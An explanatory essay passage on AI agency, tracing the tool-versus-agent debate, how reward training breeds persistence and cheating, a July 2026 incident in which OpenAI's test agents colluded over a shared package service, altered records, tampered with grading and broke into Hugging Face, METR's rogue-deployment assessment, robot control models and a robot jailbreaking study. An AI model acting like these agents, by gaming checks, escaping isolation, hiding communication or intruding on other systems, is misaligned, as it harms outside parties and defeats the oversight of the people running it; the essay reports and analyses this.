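Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought AI could be extremely useful without pursuing anything. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticized a research charity that expected advanced AI to maximize a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He called such a program a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool explains the result to a person and the agent carries out the action.

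Programmers can usually write that second step either way, so in Karnofsky's view agency would arise where somebody chose to add it. He thought the tool should be "our default picture" of general AI. He considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but described this as ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed".

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, classed Karnofsky's tool as a "planning Oracle", a system that answers questions about what to do. Nick Bostrom discussed both tools and oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) summarizes Bostrom's argument that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions or change the world to make it easier to predict. Bostrom also thought that once the software was capable enough, a tool's internal search for a good plan could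 turn up a dangerous one, so agency could appear in a program that nobody had designed as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* makes a simpler argument. A tool looking for the best plan has to consider all its owner's resources, including itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work.

Gwern expected agency to come from competition. If a person has to approve each step, and approval takes up a share *a* of the total time, even infinitely fast software can speed up the process by a factor of only 1/*a*. When approval takes half the time, the limit is a doubling. As the software gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Gwern added that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because they could choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which outside resources to consult. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so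 in principle it never has to do worse than a tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) objected that researchers usually pictured advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent. It proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what services those systems perform. *Comprehensive AI services* quotes Drexler's view that agents are "a class of service-providing products" and not a necessary engine of progress. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the example of a superhuman translation program that handles puns in hundreds of languages but has no desire to take over the world, or even to translate better. On this view, agency could be limited to some AI products.

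Karnofsky was right that the two steps are separable, and language models separate them unusually cleanly because their output is only text until another program acts on it. He was wrong to expect that only a few reckless programmers would build agents, which companies now sell as ordinary products. Gwern predicted this much better. Drexler's translator also exists, but the same model can write software and run as an agent, so the services are less separate than his example suggests.

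### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers turn a text predictor into an agent in several stages. In the first, called pretraining, they split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network's error on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 has an error of 0.11. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average error over trillions of tokens.

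To predict text well, a network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people behave. Text is full of people pursuing goals, and a good predictor can continue their plans. Gwern wrote in a later note that the danger of tool AIs had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 showed how well a model could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. But a pretrained model has no settled goal, and will continue whatever text it is given, whether a burglar's plan or a police report.

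Instruction training narrows this down. Developers train the model on examples of requests with good answers, then on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. The resulting assistant usually tries to do what the user asks. In Karnofsky's terms it is still a tool, because a person reads the answer and decides what to do.

The next stage can leave the model unchanged. An ordinary program, often called a harness, gives the model a goal and a list of commands. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing the next one. The resulting agent is essentially a softbot. If a user asks why a website is slow, the model might request the server's records, find a database query that takes nine seconds, open the file that contains the query, rewrite it and measure the speed again. A model can read only a limited amount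 of text at once, so the harness may let it save notes or replace the earlier steps with a summary.

Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to make the model better at long tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The developers only need to know how to check the result, not how to do the task. This is very useful for hard problems, but it also means the model learns whatever passes the check.

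### What the rewards teach

During training, the model also learns to persist, because an attempt that stops early usually scores nothing, while one that continues may still succeed. Unless developers specifically reward the model for reporting that it is stuck, training will favor continuing.

Cheating can spread in a similar way. As an invented example, suppose that honest attempts at a task succeed with probability *h*, attempts that use a forbidden shortcut succeed with probability *c*, and a share *s* of all attempts use the shortcut. If the next version of the model copies only the successful attempts, its share of shortcuts will be

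*s*′ = *sc* / (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*h*)

In this example, the agent initially tries the shortcut in 5% of attempts, and the shortcut works half the time. The table compares a hard task, where honest work succeeds 10% of the time, with an impossible one, where it never succeeds.

| Version of the model | Shortcuts on the hard task | Shortcuts on the impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 5% |
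| After one round | 21% | 100% |
| After two rounds | 57% | 100% |
| After three rounds | 87% | 100% |

Real training takes smaller steps and mixes many kinds of tasks, and developers penalize the shortcuts they detect. But a broken task is very harmful because, as the right-hand column shows, honest work on it never earns a reward, so it can reinforce only cheating.

Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is older than language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from a decade earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to hit the same few targets over and over without finishing the course. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reported that the newest language models were also trying to "cheat" on its tasks to get impossibly high scores.

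### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing acted on such habits outside the company. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own isolated virtual computer, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

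The makers of the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness cannot give access to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass. All the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another. On the evening of July 8, one of them posted a request for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. On average, an unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as one of the others.

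Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without breaking into anything. But they believed the grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to get around this by replacing the target software with an easier version, altering the records, and tampering with the grading. One agent with an unusually large budget assigned hundreds of jobs to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents.

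The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, grew out of this search. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day the agents got into the company's systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30 solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Early press reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the aim as stealing answers, and OpenAI also calls the search for solutions a primary driver. The two motives are hard to separate because an old record might reveal both solutions and information about the grader, and on either account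 the agents were trying to pass a test.

They did not need to do it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed on the first night. They had read a published paper about the test and assumed that the check it described applied to them. Brooks had warned about machines that rely on a stored description instead of the world, and these agents did so. A mistake like this might have made Shakey ineffective, but it led the agents to do far more damage than they would have done with a correct description.

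Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. But these objections rarely changed what the group did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they examined. These were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automatic grader and only rarely thought about deceiving people.

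Early on July 12 many of the runs ended at the same moment, probably because some outside process stopped them, and on July 13 Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI could have noticed the danger much earlier, because agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and one of its teams had seen this by late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 a different internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access.

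### How firm the findings are

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much to read in the time, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the internal model that powered the other 95%. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details, though the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

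These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of messages and the course of the attack are based on large stored datasets, which the investigators checked against each other. The findings about the agents' motives are less certain because they depend on one AI system's reading of what other AI systems wrote about their reasons. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so we have to rely on OpenAI's account for that.

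### Means, motive and opportunity

METR had assessed the risk of such behavior a few months before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four weeks in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

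METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR could draw on actual behavior as evidence of motive. According to The Decoder, its report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done.

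"Plausibly" is not a measured probability, and the assessment depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the release of its information, and each could remove details about itself. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor very relevant. The companies' control and METR's omissions would tend to make the report too mild, so they give little reason to dismiss its warning.

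The events of July supported the warning within four months. The group on the message board was large, worked for days without OpenAI's leaders understanding what it was doing, and got through the defenses of two companies. It was arguably not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started every run, and most of the activity stopped when the runs did. METR's distinction between starting such a group and making it robust therefore fit these events fairly well.

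### Scale, rewards, access and numbers

Scale alone did not cause the July incident. The boat-racing program shows that reward hacking can occur even in a tiny system, though that one could do nothing outside its game. Scaling seems to have made the agents more capable. They found previously unknown security flaws and combined them to get through several layers of defenses, which the language models of a few years earlier could not have done.

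Size does not explain well which model took part, though. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that the internal model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its training was different, and aimed at persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. If size were what mattered, we would expect the two models to behave similarly. The 95% figure does not settle this by itself, because the internal model may have supplied most of the agents in the test.

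OpenAI has more direct evidence about training. It reviewed one of the training runs that produced the internal model and found that the agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the page it had to use had no way to set one. The agent discovered that it could take control of the whole machine, changed the time that way and received its reward. OpenAI also trains its models to share work through an official messaging tool, and believes they extended this habit to channels they had improvised. The most serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during the same run.

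This fits the arithmetic of the impossible task, but it is a correlation within the training of one model. A rise during training might partly reflect growing skill, since a more capable agent finds more openings. METR has recommended a better test, which is to retrain the model without some of the data and compare the results. *Aren't AIs just tools?* claims more broadly that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. The July incident is good evidence that this can happen, but much weaker evidence that it is inevitable.

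The software around a model also matters a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI reran its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that its customers get, and found that they could become over 100 times less likely to break into other systems without being retrained. The result is preliminary and comes from a company with a strong interest in showing that its products are safe, but it suggests that the trained model alone does not determine how dangerous an agent is. Access also mattered, because without the shared package service the agents would have had no message board and no route to the internet.

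Numbers made rare discoveries likely. Suppose that only one agent in 1,000 would find a way out of its isolation. Among 1,200 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

and among 10,000 it is over 99.9%. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places, so the true chance would be lower. But once the agents could communicate, one success was enough for all of them. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

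This is a problem for Drexler's picture of separate services. By design, each agent in the test was close to what he had in mind, with one narrow task, a limited budget and no permission to contact the others. Together they behaved like a larger system that divided up work and pursued aims no user had set. A defender of Drexler can correctly reply that OpenAI failed to keep the agents separate. But the safety of such a design then depends on how well the agents are isolated, and in July they found gaps that OpenAI had not closed.

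The incident therefore shows that software can pursue unintended goals without a body, which is one part of the assumption about disembodied models. It does not show the other part, that scaling alone produces this behavior, because OpenAI had also rewarded persistence, run thousands of agents at once, connected them to a shared service and left off its usual safeguards. A company could change each of these conditions without making its models smaller.

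### Are they really agents?

By Brooks's definitions, the agents in July were situated but not embodied. They worked on live computer systems and responded to what they found there, such as a new message or a password that had stopped working. They met the behavioral definitions of agency better than any of the robots in Brooks's laboratory did. They pursued one aim for days, recovered from setbacks and chose among several quite different methods. They could also have done considerable harm, since they gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems. The harm they did was limited because they used that control mainly to look for information about a test.

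Some philosophers would deny that language-model agents have agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024) apply a standard from theories of embodied mind, which trace agency back to living things. By this standard, an agent must be an individual that keeps itself in existence through its own activity, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane. It must generate its own norms, so that events can go well or badly for it. It must also initiate exchanges with its surroundings, not merely react to them. Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a library that talks, and they conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third, even when developers add tools to make it more like an agent.

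The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He argues that organisms can have goals of their own because they build and maintain themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from outside. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms operate in a small world, where somebody has defined every problem in advance. He thinks true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge in such systems, and that public debate should concentrate on the dangers of the narrow AI we already have.

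The behavior of the July agents partly supports these philosophers' view. People set the task that started the whole enterprise, and the agents showed little sign of valuing their own continued existence. When others pressed one agent to end its run early for the sake of an experiment, it reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Worker bees also die for the hive, so a willingness to sacrifice oneself does not prove that a creature has no stake in anything, but it is what one would expect of a system with no life to protect.

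Jaeger's contrast between large and small worlds fares worse. ExploitGym was a small world, with defined targets and a defined score, but the agents did not stay in it. They had to guess how an unseen grader worked, decide whom to trust, and find their way through another company's systems, and nobody had defined those problems for them. One agent noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work from its original task. The agents' progress is hard to explain if algorithms can handle only well-defined problems.

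A more basic reply is that harm depends on what a system does. Hugging Face had to lock the intruders out whether or not anything could go well or badly for them. Philosophers may have good reasons, in biology or in ethics, to reserve the word "agent" for living things. For example, it would be absurd to blame the July agents and excuse the company that ran them. But we would then need another word for a system that persistently pursues an aim and finds new ways around obstacles, and every question about its safety would remain.

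The objection would matter more for safety if it predicted a difference in behavior. An individual agent with no stake in its own survival may well be easy to stop, but its work may continue without it. When the agent that set up the main message board was near the end of its run, a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself on the board and asked for its notes. The first agent sent a file of its main findings about cheating so that the newcomer could take over the work.

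## Robots run by general models, and autonomous weapons

The July agents could steal passwords and rewrite files, but they could not physically injure anyone directly. Companies now use close relatives of language models to control machines with arms or wheels, which can cause such injuries. This is the best current argument that bodies still matter to risk, because a general model's abilities and mistakes may have direct physical effects. Armies, meanwhile, have for decades used machines that can kill with very little intelligence.

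### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a network that outputs robot movements and is trained on images, text and robot data. Developers usually start with a model that can already answer questions about pictures, then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them steered by a person using remote control. The model learns to predict the robot's next movements from the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

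*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence. The model controls a wheeled robot with four cameras and two arms that end in two-fingered grippers. If someone puts the robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and tells it to "place the dishes in the sink", the model first uses the camera images to produce a short text describing the next step, such as "pick up the cup".

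A smaller part of the network, called the action expert, then turns this step into about one second of movement. It outputs 50 sets of targets, each with 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, base and torso, or about 900 numbers in all. Simple controllers push the joints towards these targets, 50 times a second. The model then takes new images and produces the next 50 sets. When the images show that the cup is in the sink, the model changes the text to something like "pick up the plate".

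The action expert can't simply predict the average of the movements in its training data. If some people reached for a plate from the left and others from the right, the average would send the gripper into the middle of it. The developers therefore use a method called flow matching. During training, they mix a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω*:

*τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*

where *τ* runs from 0, which is all noise, to 1, which is all movement. The network learns to estimate the difference between *a* and *ω* from the mixture. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from pure noise and adds a tenth of its estimated difference, ten times over. For example, if the right target for one joint is 0.6 and the noise happens to be −0.4, the difference is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 lead to 0.6. Different noise may lead to a different movement, but it will be a complete one, from the left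 or from the right.

This design combines features from both sides of the old dispute. Like Brooks's robots, π0.5 has no map, doesn't plan paths for its arms and relies on repeatedly observing the scene. Like the three-layer robots, it divides a task into steps, but in ordinary language and with a single network. Its successor, which Ai, Amin and colleagues described in *π0.7* (April 2026), restores more of what Brooks had removed. It adds a visual memory of a few seconds and a second network that generates pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The robot then tries to make the scene match the picture.

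π0.5's movements depend on the current step, not the overall instruction, so "pick up the knife" produces the same movement whether the purpose is to slice a zucchini or to threaten somebody. Any safety check that considers the purpose therefore has to take place in the part of the process that chooses the steps.

### Language first, movement second

Brooks expected language and reasoning to be rather simple once a machine could sense and move. Developers of general robot models worked in the opposite order, starting with a network trained on text and pictures and then teaching it to move. Only 2.4% of the examples in π0.5's first phase of training showed mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest came from other robots, the web and descriptions of the steps in a task.

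To find out what each source contributed, the company trained versions of the model without it and asked them to move particular objects to a particular place. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives the success rates:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Everything except web data | 82% | 74% |
| Everything except laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
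| Everything except data from fixed robots in varied places | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, so the two sets were probably not equally hard, and it is best to compare results within each column. Web data made almost no difference for familiar kinds of object but added 20 percentage points for unfamiliar ones. A model that has seen captioned pictures of a funnel can recognize one even if no robot in its training data touched a funnel. Data from other robots made a larger difference than web data in both columns.

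Training on text and pictures therefore gives a robot general knowledge, but not skill in moving. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a later experiment that showed this more clearly. The company trained an ordinary vision-language model on a set of difficult household tasks without first giving it broad training on robot data. That model completed none of the tasks, while the company's robot model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average.

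The reversed order also changes how a body affects risk, because developers can attach one to intelligence they have produced elsewhere instead of waiting for intelligence to develop inside a robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model that reasons about physical scenes and is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the company's general models. When a company improves its general model, it can pass some of the improvement on to its robots.

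### How well the robots work

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each task in each home. Most of these tasks took two to five minutes each. The team reports consistent success, but its score measures the share of steps completed, so a robot that moves half the dishes gets about 50%.

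A further experiment, in mock homes, varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance generally improved with the number of places, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. This is good evidence that varied training data helps a robot cope with a new home, but weaker evidence of how it would perform over months in a home with children, pets and loose rugs.

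The 2026 model, π0.7, was more flexible. Ai and colleagues gave it sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, and it followed many more of them than the earlier models had. They also had it fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert remote operators who had never folded shirts with those arms either. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better than the movements it had learned on smaller robots.

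Ai and colleagues report that the model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has seen, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They say their dataset is so large that they can't be sure which tasks are truly new.

These rates are impressive for research but poor for unsupervised work. If a job requires five new tasks and the robot gets one attempt at each, its chance of finishing is between about 8% (0.6⁵) and 33% (0.8⁵). Even with a 95% success rate per task, it would fail the job almost a quarter of the time. A language-model agent can usually retry after writing a faulty program, but robots often can't because physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, are harder to undo.

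These results all come from the company that makes the models. Butter-Bench, an outside test published by the AI testing company Andon Labs in 2025, put ordinary language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and gave them tasks involved in delivering butter around an office. The models only had to choose commands, not control joints. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Those models are now old, but the result shows that skill with text did not automatically give them a good sense of space or of what the people around them were doing.

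Andon Labs also tested whether models controlling a robot with a low battery would share confidential information in exchange for a charger. The testers asked for a picture of an open laptop's screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent one, but it was so blurry that the model may not have recognized the contents as confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed the laptop's location. This single contrived test is weak evidence that robots will leak confidential information to stay charged.

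In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues used one language model to keep rewording harmful requests until the model controlling a robot accepted them. They tested a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving car with requests such as hitting pedestrians or finding a place to set off a bomb. The method often succeeded with every request, even though the models had learned to refuse such requests in conversation. This showed that a known weakness of chatbots also affected robots controlled by language models. In these tests, however, the harmful goal came from a person, not the robot.

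### Brooks on the wrong data

Brooks expects the makers of humanoid robots to be disappointed. In September 2025, he argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that they were collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which planned to teach robots manual skills from videos of people.

He argues that machine learning systems succeeded at recognizing speech, labeling pictures and producing text by learning from data that engineers had first put into a suitable form, rather than from raw examples. Speech programs, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable method for touch, which people have never learned to record, send elsewhere and play back.

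Human hands depend on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes a film in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she takes four times as long, although she can see as well as before.

Brooks objects that most developers train robots to learn the wrong thing, which is to go directly from what they sense now to what they should do now. He says a person using their hands seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch along the way. This is an odd objection from Brooks, who became known in 1985 for taking the planner out of the robot. He suggests that the plan might be a finite state machine, which is what he used to build his robot Allen, but he is still making a considerable concession to his old opponents.

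By January 2026 Brooks had put the argument in terms of his distinction between situated and embodied machines. He wrote that current training ignores a robot's forces and inertia or tries to cancel them out, so that robots become merely situated, "just apps with legs and arms". He called this the most important sentence of his review and predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

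The best evidence against Brooks came from a test designed by Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI. In September 2025, Holson proposed 15 household challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Brooks cited both the challenges and Holson's criticisms of the training data. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of the 15, including using a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data.

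The robots had no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson explains that a wrist camera records the rubber on the fingers bending and the bread giving way under the knife, and the model can infer the force from the images. He says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision alone, and he has cut his estimate for home robots from at least fifteen years away to at least six.

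This weakens Brooks's claim about data, but it does not refute his prediction. The average success rate was 52%, and Holson warns that a different table, lamp or sock might make the robot fail. Some tasks, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag, depend on touch, and a camera cannot help with them. The robots could not do one of the gold-medal tasks, hanging up a shirt with a sleeve inside out, because the gripper did not fit into the sleeve. They had also learned mainly from recordings of people steering robots, which capture the robot's own movements, rather than from the videos of human hands that Brooks was criticizing. Physical Intelligence has since reported that skills begin to transfer from human videos to robots as its models get larger, which would weaken his argument further if it holds for delicate tasks.

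"Merely situated" is also too strong a description of these robots, because their actions immediately change their camera images and joint readings. When something blocks an arm, the joint lags behind its target, so even a robot without force sensors gets some indirect information about force. Brooks's phrase is better as a criticism of what the training leaves out than as a description of the robots.

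Brooks makes a stronger case about walking. A humanoid stays upright by driving its legs with powerful motors, and when it falls, the legs can strike whatever is nearby. Doubling every length of the robot multiplies its mass by 2³ = 8, and Brooks expects the energy it puts into its movements to grow at least as much. A simple fall has 16 times the energy, because the robot is eight times as heavy and falls twice as far. He advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot. The emergency stop is also dangerous, because cutting the power to a balancing robot may make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

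### Where deployment stands

In December 2025, speakers at a Fortune conference warned that many humanoid robots that could do backflips still struggled with stairs or a glass of water (Fortune 2025). A month later, Brooks said that companies were using remote operators in live demonstrations of robots handling objects, and planned to use remote operators for robots in customers' homes too.

On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a five-fingered hand on the humanoid Apollo 2, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). The hand can move in 22 independent ways, so developers are no longer confined to the simple grippers of π0.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that a smaller version, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically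 fewer than 200 examples, but that only selected testers can use it.

On October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers adapt its latest models to their own robots. The model runs in a data center and sends movement commands to the robot over a network. This makes the robot's skills easy to update, but it also means that anyone who breaks into the service could in principle control machines in many buildings at once, and that an attacker with no body of its own could use them to injure people.

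General models can now control many kinds of robot, but they do so in trials, with people nearby, and often fail at unfamiliar tasks. A household robot in 2026 is far more likely to hurt someone through clumsy movement than by pursuing a goal of its own.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons do not need that kind of competence. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), a person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The person therefore does not choose the particular target, or the exact time and place of the attack.

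Neither definition mentions learning or reasoning, and some weapons that fit them are decades old. Other weapons automate only the approach to a target that a person has chosen.

| Weapon | What people choose | What the machine determines |
|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Where to lay it | When to explode, from pressure or another simple trigger |
| Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, in automatic mode | When to switch the mode on | Which approaching objects are threats, and when to fire |
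| Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys radars | The area and the kind of radar signal | Which radar to dive into |
| Attack drone with automatic final guidance | The target | How to steer the last stretch if the radio link fails |

Drones of the last kind have become important in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio signals. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A person still picks the target, and the software only has to track a shape in a camera image. Even so, at the reported rates an army needs roughly a quarter as many drones for the same number of hits.

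It is harder to establish whether a drone has attacked people without a human choosing the targets. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not show that the drones had operated this way in Libya, or that they had killed anyone while doing so. News reports of the first killing by an autonomous drone went beyond this evidence.

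Having a person make the final decision to fire does not always offer much protection. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border classified a returning British jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A human formally made the decision, but nearly all the information behind it came from the machine.

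None of these weapons has much agency by the behavioral definitions. A Harpy is persistent, since it can circle for hours, but the original model has no way to find a radar that has been switched off. A mine has no flexibility. The weapons' designers and users supplied the purpose, and the machines carry out a small part of it. The July agents, by contrast, had a great deal of flexibility and choice of means but no weapon. A machine can therefore have a high degree of either lethality or agency without the other.

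The forecast about disembodied models is therefore worth arguing about only if it concerns dangerous agency. If "danger" meant deaths, the deaths caused by mines would be enough to show that machines with bodies are more dangerous. For other purposes, such as arms control, a focus on agency would be too narrow, because a weapon can do terrible harm by doing exactly what a cruel operator wants.

### Which dangers need a body

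| Danger | Does the AI system need a body? | Does it need general competence? |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid falls on a child, or a weapon misidentifies an aircraft | Yes | No |
| An army or armed group kills with large numbers of simple drones | Yes | No, because people supply the purpose |
| Agents break into computer systems, steal from them or shut them down | No | Yes |
| An AI system persuades or pays people to do physical work for it | No | Yes |
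| A robot pursues a harmful goal of its own in an unfamiliar place | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system keeps its own power stations and computers running without people | Yes | Yes |

The dangers that require only a body already exist, and cheaper motors, cameras and batteries would make them worse even without better general models. The dangers that require only general competence exist in a milder form, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. They can also cause physical harm, because computers control a lot of the machinery in hospitals and power grids. For example, an attacker can endanger patients by shutting down a hospital's network.

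The last two rows still depend on progress in robotics. A system operating without people would have to replace failed parts, repair cables and keep power stations supplied, in places that were not in its training data. Robots that succeed at 60% to 80% of unfamiliar tasks could not keep that up for long. For now, this limits how independent a hostile AI system could become, but it does much less to limit the harm such a system could do while people, knowingly or not, kept the machines running for it.

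## Current forecasts of where the danger will come from

If AI systems took over AI research, the limits of today's robots might not protect people for long, because a far more capable system could design better robots. Several forecasters now expect language models to take over AI research within a year or two. Others expect danger from a kind of learning system that nobody has built yet, and a third group expects no sudden danger from any system.

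### Language models that speed up AI research

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%.

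In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

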